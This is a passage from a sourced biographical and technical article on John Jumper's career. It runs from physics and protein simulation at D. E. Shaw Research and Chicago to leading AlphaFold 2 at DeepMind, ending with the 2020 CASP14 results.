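# John Jumper's career, from physics and protein simulation to AlphaFold and Anthropic

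## Physics at Vanderbilt and Cambridge, and the protein problem he later took up

John Jumper, an American scientist born in Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1985, led the team behind AlphaFold 2, an AI system that computes the shapes of proteins. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for that work, which he did at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. In June 2026 he announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind after nearly nine years and would take a break before joining a rival company, Anthropic, as Constantin reported in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026).

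Jumper trained as a physicist and began working on proteins only after dropping out of a physics doctorate. The protein problem he took up was already decades old.

### Proteins and their shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 kinds. A gene sets their order, with three letters of DNA for each amino acid, and the cell builds the chain by adding one amino acid at a time. The chain then folds. Some stretches wind into helices, others line up side by side as sheets, and the whole chain packs into a compact form, mostly with the water-repelling amino acids inside and the charged ones on the surface. In a podcast interview, Machine Learning Street Talk's *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left* (2026), Jumper compared a protein to an IKEA bookshelf that builds itself once you open the box.

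A protein's folded shape, called its structure, largely determines what the protein can do, because other molecules have to fit against it. The University of Chicago's *How an ‘accidental chemist’ honed his approach at UChicago* gives two examples of why researchers need to know the structure. Without it, a researcher who has hints that a protein plays a part in Alzheimer's disease will find it hard to work out what the protein binds to. Another may know that a protein helps a tumour grow but be unable to design a drug that blocks it without knowing its structure.

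In principle, a protein's sequence of amino acids should be enough to work out its structure. Christian Anfinsen unfolded proteins under reversible conditions and found that they returned to the same shape every time, a result that won him a Nobel Prize in 1972. But his result gave no method for computing the shape, and there are too many possible shapes to try them all. For a chain of 100 amino acids, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Computational Protein Design and Protein Structure Prediction* (2024), the background paper to Jumper's Nobel Prize, puts the number at around $10^{47}$, roughly what you get if each of the 99 links can sit in three positions. A chain that tried a trillion shapes a second would need more than $10^{27}$ years to get through them, yet small proteins fold within milliseconds. Biologists call this Levinthal's paradox, after Cyrus Levinthal, who made the original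 estimate. Proteins can fold this quickly because the chain follows favoured routes instead of searching at random.

### Measuring a structure

For a long time, the only reliable way to learn a protein's structure was to measure it. The main method is X-ray crystallography, which Max Perutz and John Kendrew used in the late 1950s to solve the first protein structures, those of haemoglobin and myoglobin. An experimenter makes a large quantity of the protein, crystallizes it, sends X-rays through the crystal and works out the positions of the atoms from how the X-rays scatter. The brightest X-rays come from synchrotrons, machines that Jumper describes as the size of small towns.

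Growing the crystal is often the difficult step. In a 2025 lecture that Mihai covered in *Folding Into Greatness* (2025), Jumper recalled a line from one paper's supplementary notes, to the effect that crystals began to appear after a year. The measurement could start only then. Other methods don't need crystals. Nuclear magnetic resonance reads signals from atomic nuclei in a strong magnetic field, and cryo-electron microscopy images frozen molecules with a beam of electrons, though its pictures were once so rough that people called the field "blobology".

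Jumper estimates that determining one protein structure typically takes about a year and costs perhaps 100,000 dollars. Researchers deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held only a few hundred structures until the 1990s and now holds around 200,000. Reading DNA is far easier, so biologists already know the sequences of more than 200 million proteins. Jumper told The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, that the archive grows by about 14,000 structures a year. At that rate, determining the remaining structures would take some 14,000 years. The archive later supplied AlphaFold's training data.

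### Simulating the fold, or predicting where it ends

"Protein folding" is a loose name for two different computing problems.

One is to simulate the process. In molecular dynamics, a program starts with an unfolded chain, calculates the forces on the atoms, moves them a tiny step, and repeats this until the chain settles. A step typically covers a femtosecond or two, so a millisecond of folding takes hundreds of billions of steps. In 1998 Duan and Kollman reported a run of about a microsecond in which a miniprotein of 36 amino acids reached something close to its natural shape. By 2010 other researchers had folded several small proteins correctly in runs lasting milliseconds. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences took this as proof that the physics in such programs was good enough for small proteins, but said larger ones would require too much computation for the foreseeable future. Jumper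 is more critical of the physics. In his lecture he pointed out that a simulation simplifies Schrödinger's equation, fits formulas for the forces to the result, and then runs those formulas over time, and that three successive approximations can't be expected to give an exact answer.

The other problem is structure prediction, which means working out a protein's final structure from its sequence, without having to get the folding path right. A program can therefore use any information about the final structure, including fragments of known structures and comparisons of related proteins from many species. If two positions in the chain keep changing together as the proteins evolve, they probably touch. When simulation works, it provides more information, because it gives the motion as well as the resting shape, but a biologist who wants to know where a drug might bind can usually do without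 the motion. Jumper's early research was mostly simulation, whereas AlphaFold predicts structures.

### A blind test

Claims of success in structure prediction were also sometimes misleading, mostly unintentionally. According to Mihai, some scientists believed for over 20 years that they had solved the problem, because they tested their methods on structures they already knew or refined them until they worked on particular proteins. The same method would then fail on the next protein.

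John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years, its organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have solved or are about to solve, but have not yet published. They release only the sequences, so groups can't tune their methods to the answers. Groups submit predictions by a deadline, and assessors compare them with the measured structures. The hardest targets are proteins unrelated to any known structure, because programs have no template to work from.

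CASP's main score is the global distance test, or GDT. Each amino acid has one carbon atom, the alpha carbon, that marks its place along the chain's backbone. The assessors' software lays the predicted structure over the measured one and finds the largest percentage of alpha carbons that fall within a set distance of where they should be. It repeats this for several distances and averages the results. In the usual version the distances are 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the scale of an atom):

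$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1 + P_2 + P_4 + P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_1$ is the percentage of the alpha carbons within 1 ångström, and so on. If 40% are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all within 8, the score is 70.

The averaging keeps a small misplaced section from obscuring an otherwise accurate prediction. Suppose a program places 90 of a protein's 100 amino acids perfectly but puts the other ten, a loose tail, 30 ångströms from where they belong. The GDT is 90. The more common measure, the root-mean-square deviation, squares every error before averaging. With the two structures laid over each other in the same way, it is about 9.5 ångströms, which looks like a failed prediction.

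A GDT of around 90 is considered comparable to an experimental result, since measured structures contain errors too. On the hardest targets, the best predictions averaged below 40 in every contest through 2016, the year before Jumper joined DeepMind. AlphaFold 2 scored about 90 in 2020.

### Vanderbilt

Jumper arrived at Vanderbilt University in Nashville as an undergraduate wanting to be a "laws of the universe" physicist, he told Blanding for *Boundary-Spanning Genius* (2024), a feature by the university. His heroes were the people who had discovered quantum mechanics and special relativity. His parents, both engineers, worried that he would never get a job.

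At Vanderbilt, Jumper skipped many of the introductory courses and took graduate ones. In The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Vanderbilt alumnus wins 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry* (2024), his mathematics adviser, Larry Schumaker, puts the number at about half a dozen in mathematics and as many in physics. Schumaker says that a few good students take some graduate courses every year, but that taking this many "was and remains truly exceptional". He taught Jumper in two of them, both in computational mathematics. Jumper graduated in 2007 with a BS in mathematics and physics, according to Vanderbilt University's *John Jumper B.S. Math ’07 wins Nobel Prize* (2024).

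Vanderbilt's physics department graduated only ten or twelve students a year and had many professors, so an undergraduate could try several kinds of research. Jumper worked on condensed matter with Kalman Varga, on lasers with Richard Haglund and on high-energy physics with Robert "Med" Webster. High-energy physics, which uses very large accelerators to study the smallest known particles, was the closest to the laws of the universe, but working in it put him off the idea of studying those laws.

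Jumper told The Vanderbilt Hustler, the student newspaper, in November 2024 that he had asked when the experiment he was working on would turn on. One professor answered that it would be a while and that he might have retired by then. Another said that he might not be around. Jumper says he realised "almost immediately" that he wanted something with more immediacy. He credits Vanderbilt with letting him rule out a path as an undergraduate instead of in graduate school.

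### Cambridge

He had to rule out another one in graduate school. In 2007 he won a Marshall Scholarship, a British award that pays for Americans to do postgraduate study in the United Kingdom. Varga recommended the Cavendish Laboratory, Cambridge's physics department. He had taught Jumper graduate statistical physics and had often talked with him about condensed matter theory, which deals with how huge numbers of atoms behave together in solids and liquids. Jumper enrolled at the Cavendish for a PhD in that field and joined St Edmund's College.

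The Association of Marshall Scholars' profile *The Prediction Problem* gives the fullest account of what followed. He struggled to settle into his college, and struggled even more to care about the physics. He remembers "being totally uninterested" in what others in the group described as the goals of their research. "The only application was high-pressure hydrogen at the center of Jupiter," he said.

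The joke refers to a real subject, as theorists at Cambridge did study hydrogen under extreme pressure. Drummond, Monserrat and colleagues (2015), in *Quantum Monte Carlo study of the phase diagram of solid molecular hydrogen*, explain that the subject relies heavily on theory because hydrogen scatters X-rays only weakly, so experiment alone cannot establish how the atoms in the solid are arranged. Jumper is not an author, and the paper came out seven years after he left, but his own research was probably similar. He recalls a phone interview for his next job in which he began explaining basic quantum mechanics to an electrical engineer. The engineer stopped him, said that he used to do quantum Monte Carlo work (solving quantum equations by random sampling) himself, and asked a detailed question about Jumper's method.

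This physics was far removed from daily life. Jumper says he was later hooked on proteins by the thought that "if we do this right, someone goes home from the hospital".

Jumper gave these interviews after the Nobel Prize, at least sixteen years after he left Cambridge. They are good evidence of how he now sees his reasons, and his accounts are consistent. He told Arkansas Business, for *Nobel Prize Winner John Jumper’s Path From Little Rock to World Renown*, that he didn't "love" his area of physics, which is milder than "totally uninterested" but similar in meaning. However, the interviews all rely on his memory, so they can't establish how he saw things in 2007. Schumaker's recommendation letter does date from the time, but it only predicts success "in whatever direction he chooses to go". Jumper's account also doesn't explain why, having just learned that he wanted quick, tangible results,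 he chose a doctorate in abstract theory. Perhaps condensed matter looked practical compared with particle physics, or perhaps he took longer to learn the lesson than the anecdote suggests.

After a year, Jumper told his adviser that he was leaving. He left with an MPhil, a research master's degree, and Cambridge's own pages give different years for it. One copy of the University of Cambridge's Nobel announcement (2024) gives 2008, as do St Edmund's College's *Alumnus Dr John Jumper awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry* (2024) and the CV in the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *Dr. John M. Jumper* (2025). Another copy of the announcement gives 2011, as does the university's computer science department.

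The year 2008 is almost certainly right for the work itself. The copy that gives 2008 looks newer, because it includes a later correction to the number of Cambridge laureates that is missing from the copy that gives 2011. *John Michael Jumper*, the BBVA Foundation's award biography, also says he started his doctorate in Chicago in 2011, after three years in a job. Cambridge may have formally conferred the degree that year, but that is a guess.

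Jumper remembers asking himself, "I'm an unemployed physicist. What do I do?" He applied to finance firms, including D. E. Shaw, which had no finance job for him but did have a research group that studied how proteins move.

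## Protein simulation at D. E. Shaw Research and the University of Chicago

Jumper recalls in The Vanderbilt Hustler that when the firm asked whether he knew about that group, he answered, "No, but that sounds way better." He had planned to work for a year or two and then start a new doctorate in the United States, but he stayed about three years.

The group was D. E. Shaw Research in New York, which had built a supercomputer solely to simulate molecules. Kevin Bowers, the electrical engineer who had interviewed Jumper by phone, became his mentor. Jumper says Bowers knew how many instructions his own programs contained and which parts were slow, knowledge that mattered a great deal in this line of work.

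### Molecular dynamics

A molecular dynamics program calculates the force on every atom using a set of formulas called a force field. Bonded forces act within small groups of atoms linked by chemical bonds. Van der Waals forces act between all atoms but fade quickly with distance. Electrostatic forces fade slowly, so the program has to account for distant atoms too.

The program then moves the atoms according to Newton's laws. In the simplest version, an atom with mass $m$, velocity $v$ and position $x$ feels a force $F$ for a short time $\Delta t$:

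$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{F}{m}\,\Delta t, \qquad x \leftarrow x + v\,\Delta t$$

Now that the atoms have moved, all the forces have changed, and the program starts again.

The time step has to be short because atoms vibrate quickly, and a long step would throw them past where they should turn back. Fixing the lengths of bonds to hydrogen atoms removes the fastest vibrations. With that trick the New York group could use steps of 2.5 femtoseconds, so a millisecond took

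$$\frac{10^{-3}\ \text{s}}{2.5\times10^{-15}\ \text{s}} = 4\times10^{11}\ \text{steps.}$$

*Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, a 2009 conference paper by Shaw, Dror and colleagues, reports that one simulation step took 88.5 milliseconds on a single core of an ordinary processor for a benchmark system of 23,558 atoms, consisting of a protein in water. At that rate, simulating a millisecond of the protein's motion would take about 1,100 years.

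Adding processors speeds up a simulation only to a point, because each step depends on the one before. Processors can share the work within a step, but they have to exchange results before starting the next. On a cluster of 512 ordinary computers, the group's own software simulated 471 nanoseconds a day, and using more computers slowed it down. Most researchers got 100 nanoseconds a day or less, so a millisecond would take them at least 27 years. The longest protein simulation anyone else had published covered 10 microseconds and took over three months.

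### Anton

The group therefore built Anton, a machine that could do little except molecular dynamics. The first full-size Anton, with 512 chips, began running in October 2008. It divided the simulated volume into an 8 × 8 × 8 grid of boxes and assigned one box to each chip. Each chip had 32 circuits that only computed the interaction between two points, and a message between chips took tens of nanoseconds, compared with microseconds in a cluster.

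The designers also changed the mathematics to suit Anton's circuits. Programs usually split the electrostatic calculation in two, handling nearby atoms pair by pair and the rest on a grid. Moving the boundary from 9 to 13 ångströms and using a coarser grid doubles the time an ordinary processor takes per step, because there are many more pairs to compute. The same change cuts Anton's time per step by more than half, because Anton computes pairs quickly.

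Its showpiece was a run of 1,031 microseconds, a little over a millisecond, on a protein called BPTI. Anton simulated 9.8 microseconds a day, or about 45,000 steps a second, so the run must have taken about 105 days. Bio-IT World's *Watching Proteins Fold with Anton* (2010) gives about 100. Only 892 of the 17,758 particles in the simulation were atoms of the protein, and nearly all the rest represented water.

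Jumper co-authored research that Anton made possible. He did not co-author the paper on the machine itself, and its design must have been largely settled before he arrived.

### Watching proteins fold and move

Jumper is the eighth of eleven authors on Shaw's *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins*, published in *Science* in 2010. Researchers had tuned their force-field formulas on much shorter runs, and nobody knew whether the formulas would still give realistic behaviour in runs a hundred times as long.

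The group first simulated two small proteins, each starting as a straight chain. One was a piece of villin, which consists of helices, and the other was FiP35, a fast-folding protein whose strands form a sheet. Villin folded after 68 microseconds and FiP35 after 38, both to within about 1 ångström of the measured structure. Using the same force field for both was a useful check, because one that favored sheets too strongly could have folded FiP35 for the wrong reason but would have had trouble folding villin.

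The group next simulated FiP35 twice, for 100 microseconds each time, at a temperature where it should keep folding and unfolding. It did so 15 times. Folding took 10 microseconds on average, plus or minus 3, compared with 14 in experiments.

FiP35 folded in the same order every time. It has two hairpins, each made of two strands joined by a tight turn. The tip of the first hairpin formed first, then the rest of that hairpin, then the second hairpin, and finally the water-repelling core packed together. Earlier simulations of this family of proteins had found several parallel routes, but those runs were shorter than the time the protein needs to fold. To find out why one route dominated, the group simulated each hairpin on its own. The first was folded 25% of the time and the second only 4%, so the more stable hairpin forms first.

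The BPTI simulation started from a folded protein. Over the millisecond, the protein switched between a few distinct shapes, staying in each for 6 to 26 microseconds on average. Its side chains, the parts of the amino acids that stick out from the backbone, moved about a thousand times faster. A simulation of one or two microseconds would probably have shown only one shape.

The force field was good but not exact. The simulated FiP35 melted at a temperature about 40 degrees too high. BPTI spent 27% of its time near the shape seen in crystals and 56% in another shape that experimenters had also detected, which doesn't match the experimental balance. The group attributed this to an energy error of a few times $kT$, the typical energy of thermal motion. That error is about as small as such force fields achieve. They also warned that success with two proteins didn't mean the same force field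 would fold others.

The paper doesn't list who did what, so Jumper's contribution is unclear. The Association of Marshall Scholars says that he learned molecular dynamics at the company and created a programming language there for structure prediction. Science Friday, an American radio programme, says in a short biography that he also simulated supercooled liquids, which remain liquid below their freezing point. The biography doesn't link that work to a publication.

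### An accidental chemist

Jumper enjoyed the research but worried that it had no connection to what anyone would do next in a laboratory. A colleague knew a professor in the chemistry department at the University of Chicago, and Jumper went there for his doctorate. "When I started, I knew no chemistry. None," he told the University of Chicago. He had to help teach introductory chemistry to undergraduates and managed to stay a week ahead of them.

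His two supervisors, the theorist Karl Freed and the experimentalist Tobin Sosnick, ran a joint laboratory. He also spent three months making proteins in Steven Meredith's laboratory. He concluded that "the lab and I were better apart", but he says the experience taught him what experimenters find easy and hard, and where their uncertainty comes from.

Jumper's approach was unusual in the field. He recalls that early in his doctorate, people thought of statistical methods as slightly disreputable pattern matching, while real physicists "did proper integrals on proper things". In the acknowledgements of his 2017 thesis, titled *New Methods Using Rigorous Machine Learning for Coarse-Grained Protein Folding and Dynamics*, he thanked Sosnick for giving him the freedom to mix physics, statistics and computer science.

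Jumper also wrote in his thesis that running one simulation across many processors is possible but takes "enormous engineering effort", citing Anton's successor as the example. Most researchers have ordinary processors that work well separately. He proposed using these to run short simulations of hundreds of different proteins, seeing where the results went wrong, and correcting the energy formulas. The training would take a lot of computation but would be needed only once, and anyone could then run the model with little computation.

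### Upside

For this to work, each simulation had to be very fast. Jumper wrote a program called Upside, which uses a coarse-grained model, one that replaces groups of atoms with fewer units. Upside moves only three atoms per amino acid, all in the backbone. It calculates the positions of the backbone's oxygen and hydrogen atoms from those three, and it replaces the surrounding water with friction and random forces.

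Side chains were the difficult part. They are packed tightly in a folded protein and collide with one another, so the backbone often can't move until several of them have moved. But leaving them out removes most of what makes one protein different from another.

*Accurate calculation of side chain packing and free energy* (Jumper, Faruk and colleagues, 2018) describes the solution. Upside represents each side chain as a single directional bead that can occupy one, three or six positions, depending on the amino acid. This alone saves a lot of computation. Two neighbouring arginines with six positions each have 36 combinations, compared with 6,561 in a standard library, which gives each arginine side chain 81 positions.

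Upside then skips the shuffling. At every step it assumes that the side chains have already settled around the backbone, and it calculates how likely each bead is to be in each place. It needs the free energy of the backbone position $b$, which takes in every possible arrangement $s$ of the side chains. With energies in units of $kT$,

$$F(b) = -\ln \sum_s e^{-E(b,s)}.$$

A side chain with two possible positions, whose energies are 0 and 1, will be in the first about 73% of the time, and its free energy is $-\ln(1 + e^{-1})$, or about −0.31. This is lower than the energy of either position because being able to occupy both is itself favourable. The backbone moves towards lower free energy, over a much smoother landscape than if it had to push past each side chain. The paper compares this to the way physicists treat electrons as adjusting instantly to the slower atomic nuclei.

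The sum is far too long to do directly, because a protein of 76 amino acids with three possible positions for each side chain has about $10^{36}$ arrangements. Upside instead uses an approximation called belief propagation. The program guesses the probabilities of each side chain's positions, revises them using the neighbours' probabilities, and repeats the revision until the numbers stop changing, often after 10 to 20 rounds. The method accounts for how pairs of side chains depend on each other but leaves out patterns that appear only among three or more.

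### Learning the energies

Jumper fitted Upside's values for $E$ to structures in the Protein Data Bank instead of deriving them from the physics of atoms.

In the first round of training, he held the backbones of 6,255 protein chains fixed and adjusted the energies until the model gave the highest probability to the side-chain positions measured in experiments. On structures not used in training, the published version got the first rotation angle of the side chain right 91.0% of the time. SCWRL4, a standard program for the task, got 89.5% right and took about 300 times as long.

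Good packing didn't guarantee correct folding. In the thesis, most of the test proteins drifted away from their real structures when Jumper let the backbone move. Results were better in the 2018 paper, where three of four small proteins came within 3 ångströms of their real structures in under two days of processor time. But the researchers had chosen the strength of the backbone's hydrogen bonds by hand to make those simulations work. The fourth protein, from the same family as FiP35, didn't fold properly.

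For the second round Jumper trained the energies on moving proteins, using a machine-learning method called contrastive divergence. The program simulates each protein twice from its measured structure. It holds one copy close to that structure and lets the other drift. If the free copy forms too many hydrogen bonds, say, then the model has made them too attractive and should weaken them. For any parameter $\theta$ in the energy, the rule is

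$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \epsilon\left(\left\langle \frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta} \right\rangle_{\text{free}} - \left\langle \frac{\partial E}{\partial \theta} \right\rangle_{\text{real}}\right)$$

where the brackets are averages over each simulation and $\epsilon$ is a small step size. (The equation printed in the thesis and the later paper has the two averages the other way round, which would make the model worse. A diagram in the thesis has them in this order.)

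Suppose the energy is $-\theta$ times the number of contacts between amino acids, in units of $kT$. Then $\partial E/\partial\theta$ is minus the number of contacts. If real structures average 10 contacts and simulated ones average 7, the bracket is $-7 - (-10) = 3$. This is the gradient of the log-likelihood, which measures how quickly the real structures become more probable as $\theta$ rises. With a step size of 0.1, $\theta$ goes up by 0.3. This makes contacts more attractive, so the next simulation should form more of them. If it averages 9, the gradient falls to 1. When the average reaches 10, the gradient is zero and $\theta$ stops changing.

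Upside had nearly 20,000 parameters, and the rule adjusted all of them together. This matters because the energies compete, so strengthening one by hand to fix a fault can easily cause another. In *Trajectory-based training enables protein simulations with accurate folding and Boltzmann ensembles*, Jumper, Faruk and colleagues (2018) used 456 proteins in batches of 12 and updated the parameters after each batch. Each simulation lasted about ten minutes. During training, the average distance between the drifting copies and the real structures fell from 6 ångströms to 3.

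Ten minutes is far too short for a simulated protein to unfold and refold, so the model learned only how to keep a folded protein folded. Jumper was betting that the same energies would also guide an unfolded chain to the correct structure.

### What Upside could fold

In the thesis, Jumper tested 12 small proteins after removing their relatives from the training set. Starting from random unfolded chains, ten came within 3 ångströms of the real structure at some point. The best, a protein of 28 amino acids, came within 0.7 ångströms, and the worst, with 80 amino acids, got no closer than 4.3. The FiP35 relative now reached 0.9. For each protein, he ran 16 copies at different temperatures for about three days, with one processor per copy.

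The 2018 paper extended the test to 23 proteins. For all 20 with fewer than 100 amino acids, the simulation's closest attempt was within 5 ångströms of the real structure, and for just over half it was within 3. These figures make the method look better than it would be in practice, because picking out the closest attempt requires knowing the real structure. A biologist studying an unknown protein would have to take the shape that the simulation visited most, which was wrong for some proteins. One protein spent much of its time in the simulation as a mirror image of its real shape.

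To find out what was going wrong, the researchers started some simulations from the real structure and others from an unfolded chain. If both reached the same mix of shapes, the simulations had run long enough. About half the proteins passed this test, but a few of those settled into a wrong shape, which means the energies were wrong. Others, including the 76-amino-acid protein ubiquitin, needed more time.

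Seven of the 23 were targets from the 2014 CASP contest. Upside did well on some, but it failed on the three largest, which had between 115 and 178 amino acids. It performed about as well as two other physics-based programs, although both of those also used a tool that drew on evolutionary information. Their predictions were made without knowledge of the correct structures, which Upside's developers already had access to. Jumper acknowledged in the thesis that he had made some decisions about the form of the energies after seeing how the test proteins folded, but he expected any bias to be small.

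Upside's main advantage was that it needed much less computing power. According to the thesis abstract, it could fold some small proteins with near-ångström accuracy "in hours on a home computer", whereas Anton had needed a room of custom chips. Anton's simulations are more detailed. They include the water and track physical time, so the group could compare folding times with experiments. Time in Upside has no fixed relation to seconds, and its unfolded chains keep more hydrogen bonds than they should.

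Sosnick's group still uses the code. In 2024 Sosnick called Jumper "the graduate student that keeps on giving"; he and his colleagues had recently won a National Science Foundation grant to extend the code to other questions. Upside is well suited to studying how proteins move, as Jumper intended.

By the end of Jumper's doctorate, according to the Marshall profile, the method still needed roughly a week and a lot of computing to predict the structure of a single protein, and he didn't feel that he had solved the problem. In his published results, its predictions were also poor for proteins longer than about 100 amino acids, and many proteins are several times that size. After a few months as a postdoctoral researcher with Sosnick, he left in 2017 for DeepMind, where a team was trying to predict structures directly with a neural network, without simulation.

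## Leading AlphaFold at DeepMind

DeepMind had been working on proteins for more than a year when Jumper joined. Demis Hassabis, its co-founder and chief executive, says in Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved* that the project began "roughly the day after" his team returned from Seoul, where its program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some of his researchers had spent a week training an AI to play Foldit, a protein-folding video game. Durrani writes in *How AI protein structure prediction and design won the Nobel prize* that they had found the problem by searching for "grand challenges in biology".

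Jumper heard rumours of the project near the end of his doctorate and applied. *John Jumper*, a biography by the Canadian prize foundation Gairdner, says Hassabis recruited him in late 2017 and he became research lead in 2018. Jumper told the New Statesman, a British magazine, that he was one of only two people on the team with a background in biology. The others were physicists and computer scientists, and he wondered whether to teach them what a protein was. Most of them had become structural biologists anyway after a year or more of treating AlphaFold as a computing problem.

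### AlphaFold 1

The first AlphaFold worked in two stages. A neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting its internal numbers, estimated the distance between each pair of amino acids in the folded protein. A second program then searched for a shape that fitted those distances.

The network's main input was a multiple sequence alignment, which lines up a protein's sequence with those of its evolutionary relatives to show which positions changed together. DeepMind treated the task as image recognition and used a standard type of network from computer vision, because a table of every pair of amino acids is like a picture with one pixel per pair. For each pair, the network gave a probability for each of 64 ranges of distance between the two amino acids.

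The second stage turned these probabilities into an energy:

$$V = -\sum_{i<j} \ln \frac{P(d_{ij}\mid \text{sequence, relatives})}{P(d_{ij}\mid \text{length})}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between amino acids $i$ and $j$, and the denominator is the probability of that distance for a protein of the same length whose sequence is unknown. If the network gives a 30% chance that two amino acids are 8 ångströms apart, and the chance for an unknown sequence is 3%, this pair adds $-\ln 10$, or about −2.3, to the total for a shape with that distance. The program twisted the backbone a little at a time to lower the total. Smaller terms scored the backbone's angles and penalized overlapping atoms.

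The CASP13 results came out in December 2018. Assessors divide proteins into domains, the parts that fold separately. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) reports that AlphaFold predicted the overall shape with high accuracy for 24 of the 43 hardest domains, compared with 14 for the next best group. AlphaFold's average GDT on difficult targets was about 60. John Moult, the contest's co-founder, told Durrani that the result was a surprise "but not one that blew your socks off", because other groups had taken similar approaches and some came close.

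Jumper was one of five researchers who contributed equally to that paper, but he didn't lead the work. DeepMind's contest slides, *De novo protein folding using statistical potentials from deep learning*, name Andrew Senior as team lead. They also list "false confidence" among the problems, because the system's several predictions for a protein could all be similar but wrong. In his 2025 lecture, which Mihai covered, Jumper said the predictions were "far below what experimentalists needed to trust it".

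### Starting again

Jumper thought AlphaFold 1, a well-tuned image network, was too close to pure deep learning. He told Durrani that he had wanted the next system to draw more on the physics of proteins.

The team first tried to predict structures without evolutionary information. In his Nobel lecture, *Building chemical and biological intuition into protein structure prediction* (2024), Jumper says the goal was to learn how to build physics into the network. This approach also forced the team to throw away its highly tuned systems. The new network directly moved amino acids around in space. By about October 2018, before the contest results were out, the researchers were feeding it AlphaFold 1's distance predictions. The combination scored about 2 GDT points below AlphaFold 1, but it strongly suggested that one network could produce a structure without a separate fitting stage.

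They then started again on the evolutionary data. They hid parts of the alignment and trained a network to fill them in. To do that well, the network had to learn which positions change together, so nobody had to choose a formula for measuring those relationships. The network alternated between processing each sequence and comparing the sequences with one another. Jumper says it was almost immediately better than their earlier work because these operations matched the scientific problem.

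The rebuild as a whole went less smoothly. Jumper told the Association of Marshall Scholars that for several months the new system "wasn't better" than the old one. He was nervous about being in charge, and he remembers the day they finally edged past AlphaFold 1 as a relief, because DeepMind's leadership had begun telling him that he should really do well on this problem. (The profile puts the two contests in 2017 and 2018, but their results came out in 2018 and 2020.)

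Hassabis had pushed for what Jumper calls "leaderboard-driven development". The team tested every change on the same 100 proteins and ranked the result against all previous versions. Jumper could see each day whether he was making progress, whereas his earlier simulations had needed too much computing power to test thoroughly. He told Machine Learning Street Talk that a researcher whose ideas fail nine times out of ten is doing very well. In one experiment, someone deleted the remaining image-recognition layers, and the network became more accurate.

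Researchers can unintentionally tune their method to a fixed set of test proteins. CASP14 would show whether the AlphaFold team had done so.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

Given a protein's sequence, AlphaFold 2 searches databases for related sequences and known structures of similar proteins. It then sets up two tables. One is the multiple sequence alignment, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position. The other, called the pair representation, has a cell for every pair of amino acids in the protein. Each cell contains a list of numbers that describe how the two amino acids are related in space.

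The **Evoformer** is the largest part of the network, a stack of 48 blocks that revise both tables. It relies on attention, a technique in which the network learns how much weight to give each part of its input. Each block also passes information between the tables, so a better estimate of the shape can change how the network processes the sequences, and vice versa.

The network gets from the alignment to the pairs by multiplying the numbers for two positions in each sequence and adding up the results. Suppose it has learned to mark positively charged amino acids as +1 and negatively charged ones as −1. In four related proteins, one position has the values +1, +1, −1, −1 and another has −1, −1, +1, +1. The products add up to −4, which suggests that the two positions change together and may touch. If the second position had the values +1, −1, +1, −1, the sum would be 0. The real network learns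 its own numbers and uses many for each position.

Other steps work on triangles of amino acids. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A and C can't be more than 11 apart. Separate guesses about each pair can easily break this rule, and then no three-dimensional shape will fit them. The Evoformer therefore updates its information about each pair using the other two sides of the triangles that pair belongs to. This makes the rule easier for the network to learn, but doesn't enforce it.

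Next, the **structure module** turns the tables into a shape. It treats each amino acid's section of backbone as a small rigid triangle that can move and turn freely, and it starts with all the triangles at the same point. It ignores that the amino acids form a chain. AlphaFold 1 had kept the chain intact, and Jumper compares folding it to controlling a robot arm with 900 joints, where turning one joint moves everything beyond it. With the chain broken up, all the parts can move into place at the same time, in about eight steps.

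Jumper says he came up with the module's form of attention around the time he started at DeepMind. Each amino acid gets a few points in space, positioned relative to its own triangle, and the distances between points help determine which amino acids influence each other. Rotating the whole protein doesn't change those distances, so it doesn't change the result.

He thinks the triangles mattered more for scoring errors in training. The training program lines up the predicted and true structures on one amino acid, measures how far the atoms are from where they should be, and repeats this for every other amino acid. The score penalises mirror images, which a score based only on distances can't do because a shape and its reflection have identical distances. One protein in Jumper's Upside simulations had been stuck in such a reflection.

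In a process called recycling, AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back into the network and runs the network again, for four passes in all. Jumper recalls that the team wanted to give the network more layers for hard proteins, but the processor had no memory left, so they reused the layers they had.

The network also estimates its own accuracy for each amino acid on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper, Evans and colleagues compared these estimates with the real accuracy on 10,795 protein chains newer than the training data. Chains with an estimate of 90 had a real accuracy of about 89 on average, though individual chains varied (the correlation was 0.76). Biologists can therefore see which parts of a prediction to trust, which was difficult with AlphaFold 1 because it was overconfident.

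The team trained the network on structures from the Protein Data Bank released by the end of April 2018. The team then used it to predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of those and the Protein Data Bank structures. The main training took about a week, and fine-tuning took four more days.

The physics in this design is mostly geometry. AlphaFold 2 has no formula for the energy of a hydrogen bond, yet it forms hydrogen bonds well. It uses a conventional force field only at the end, to correct bond geometry, and this step doesn't make the predictions more accurate. Jumper told The Chicago Maroon that the team had also tried writing a simulation, but it didn't predict well with so little data. He described the approach that worked as "halfway between" simulation and pure machine learning.

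### The 2020 contest

DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14 between May and July 2020, and the results came out in November. Excluding the worst-predicted 5% of each protein, its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best group's was 2.8. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 and 3.5 ångströms.

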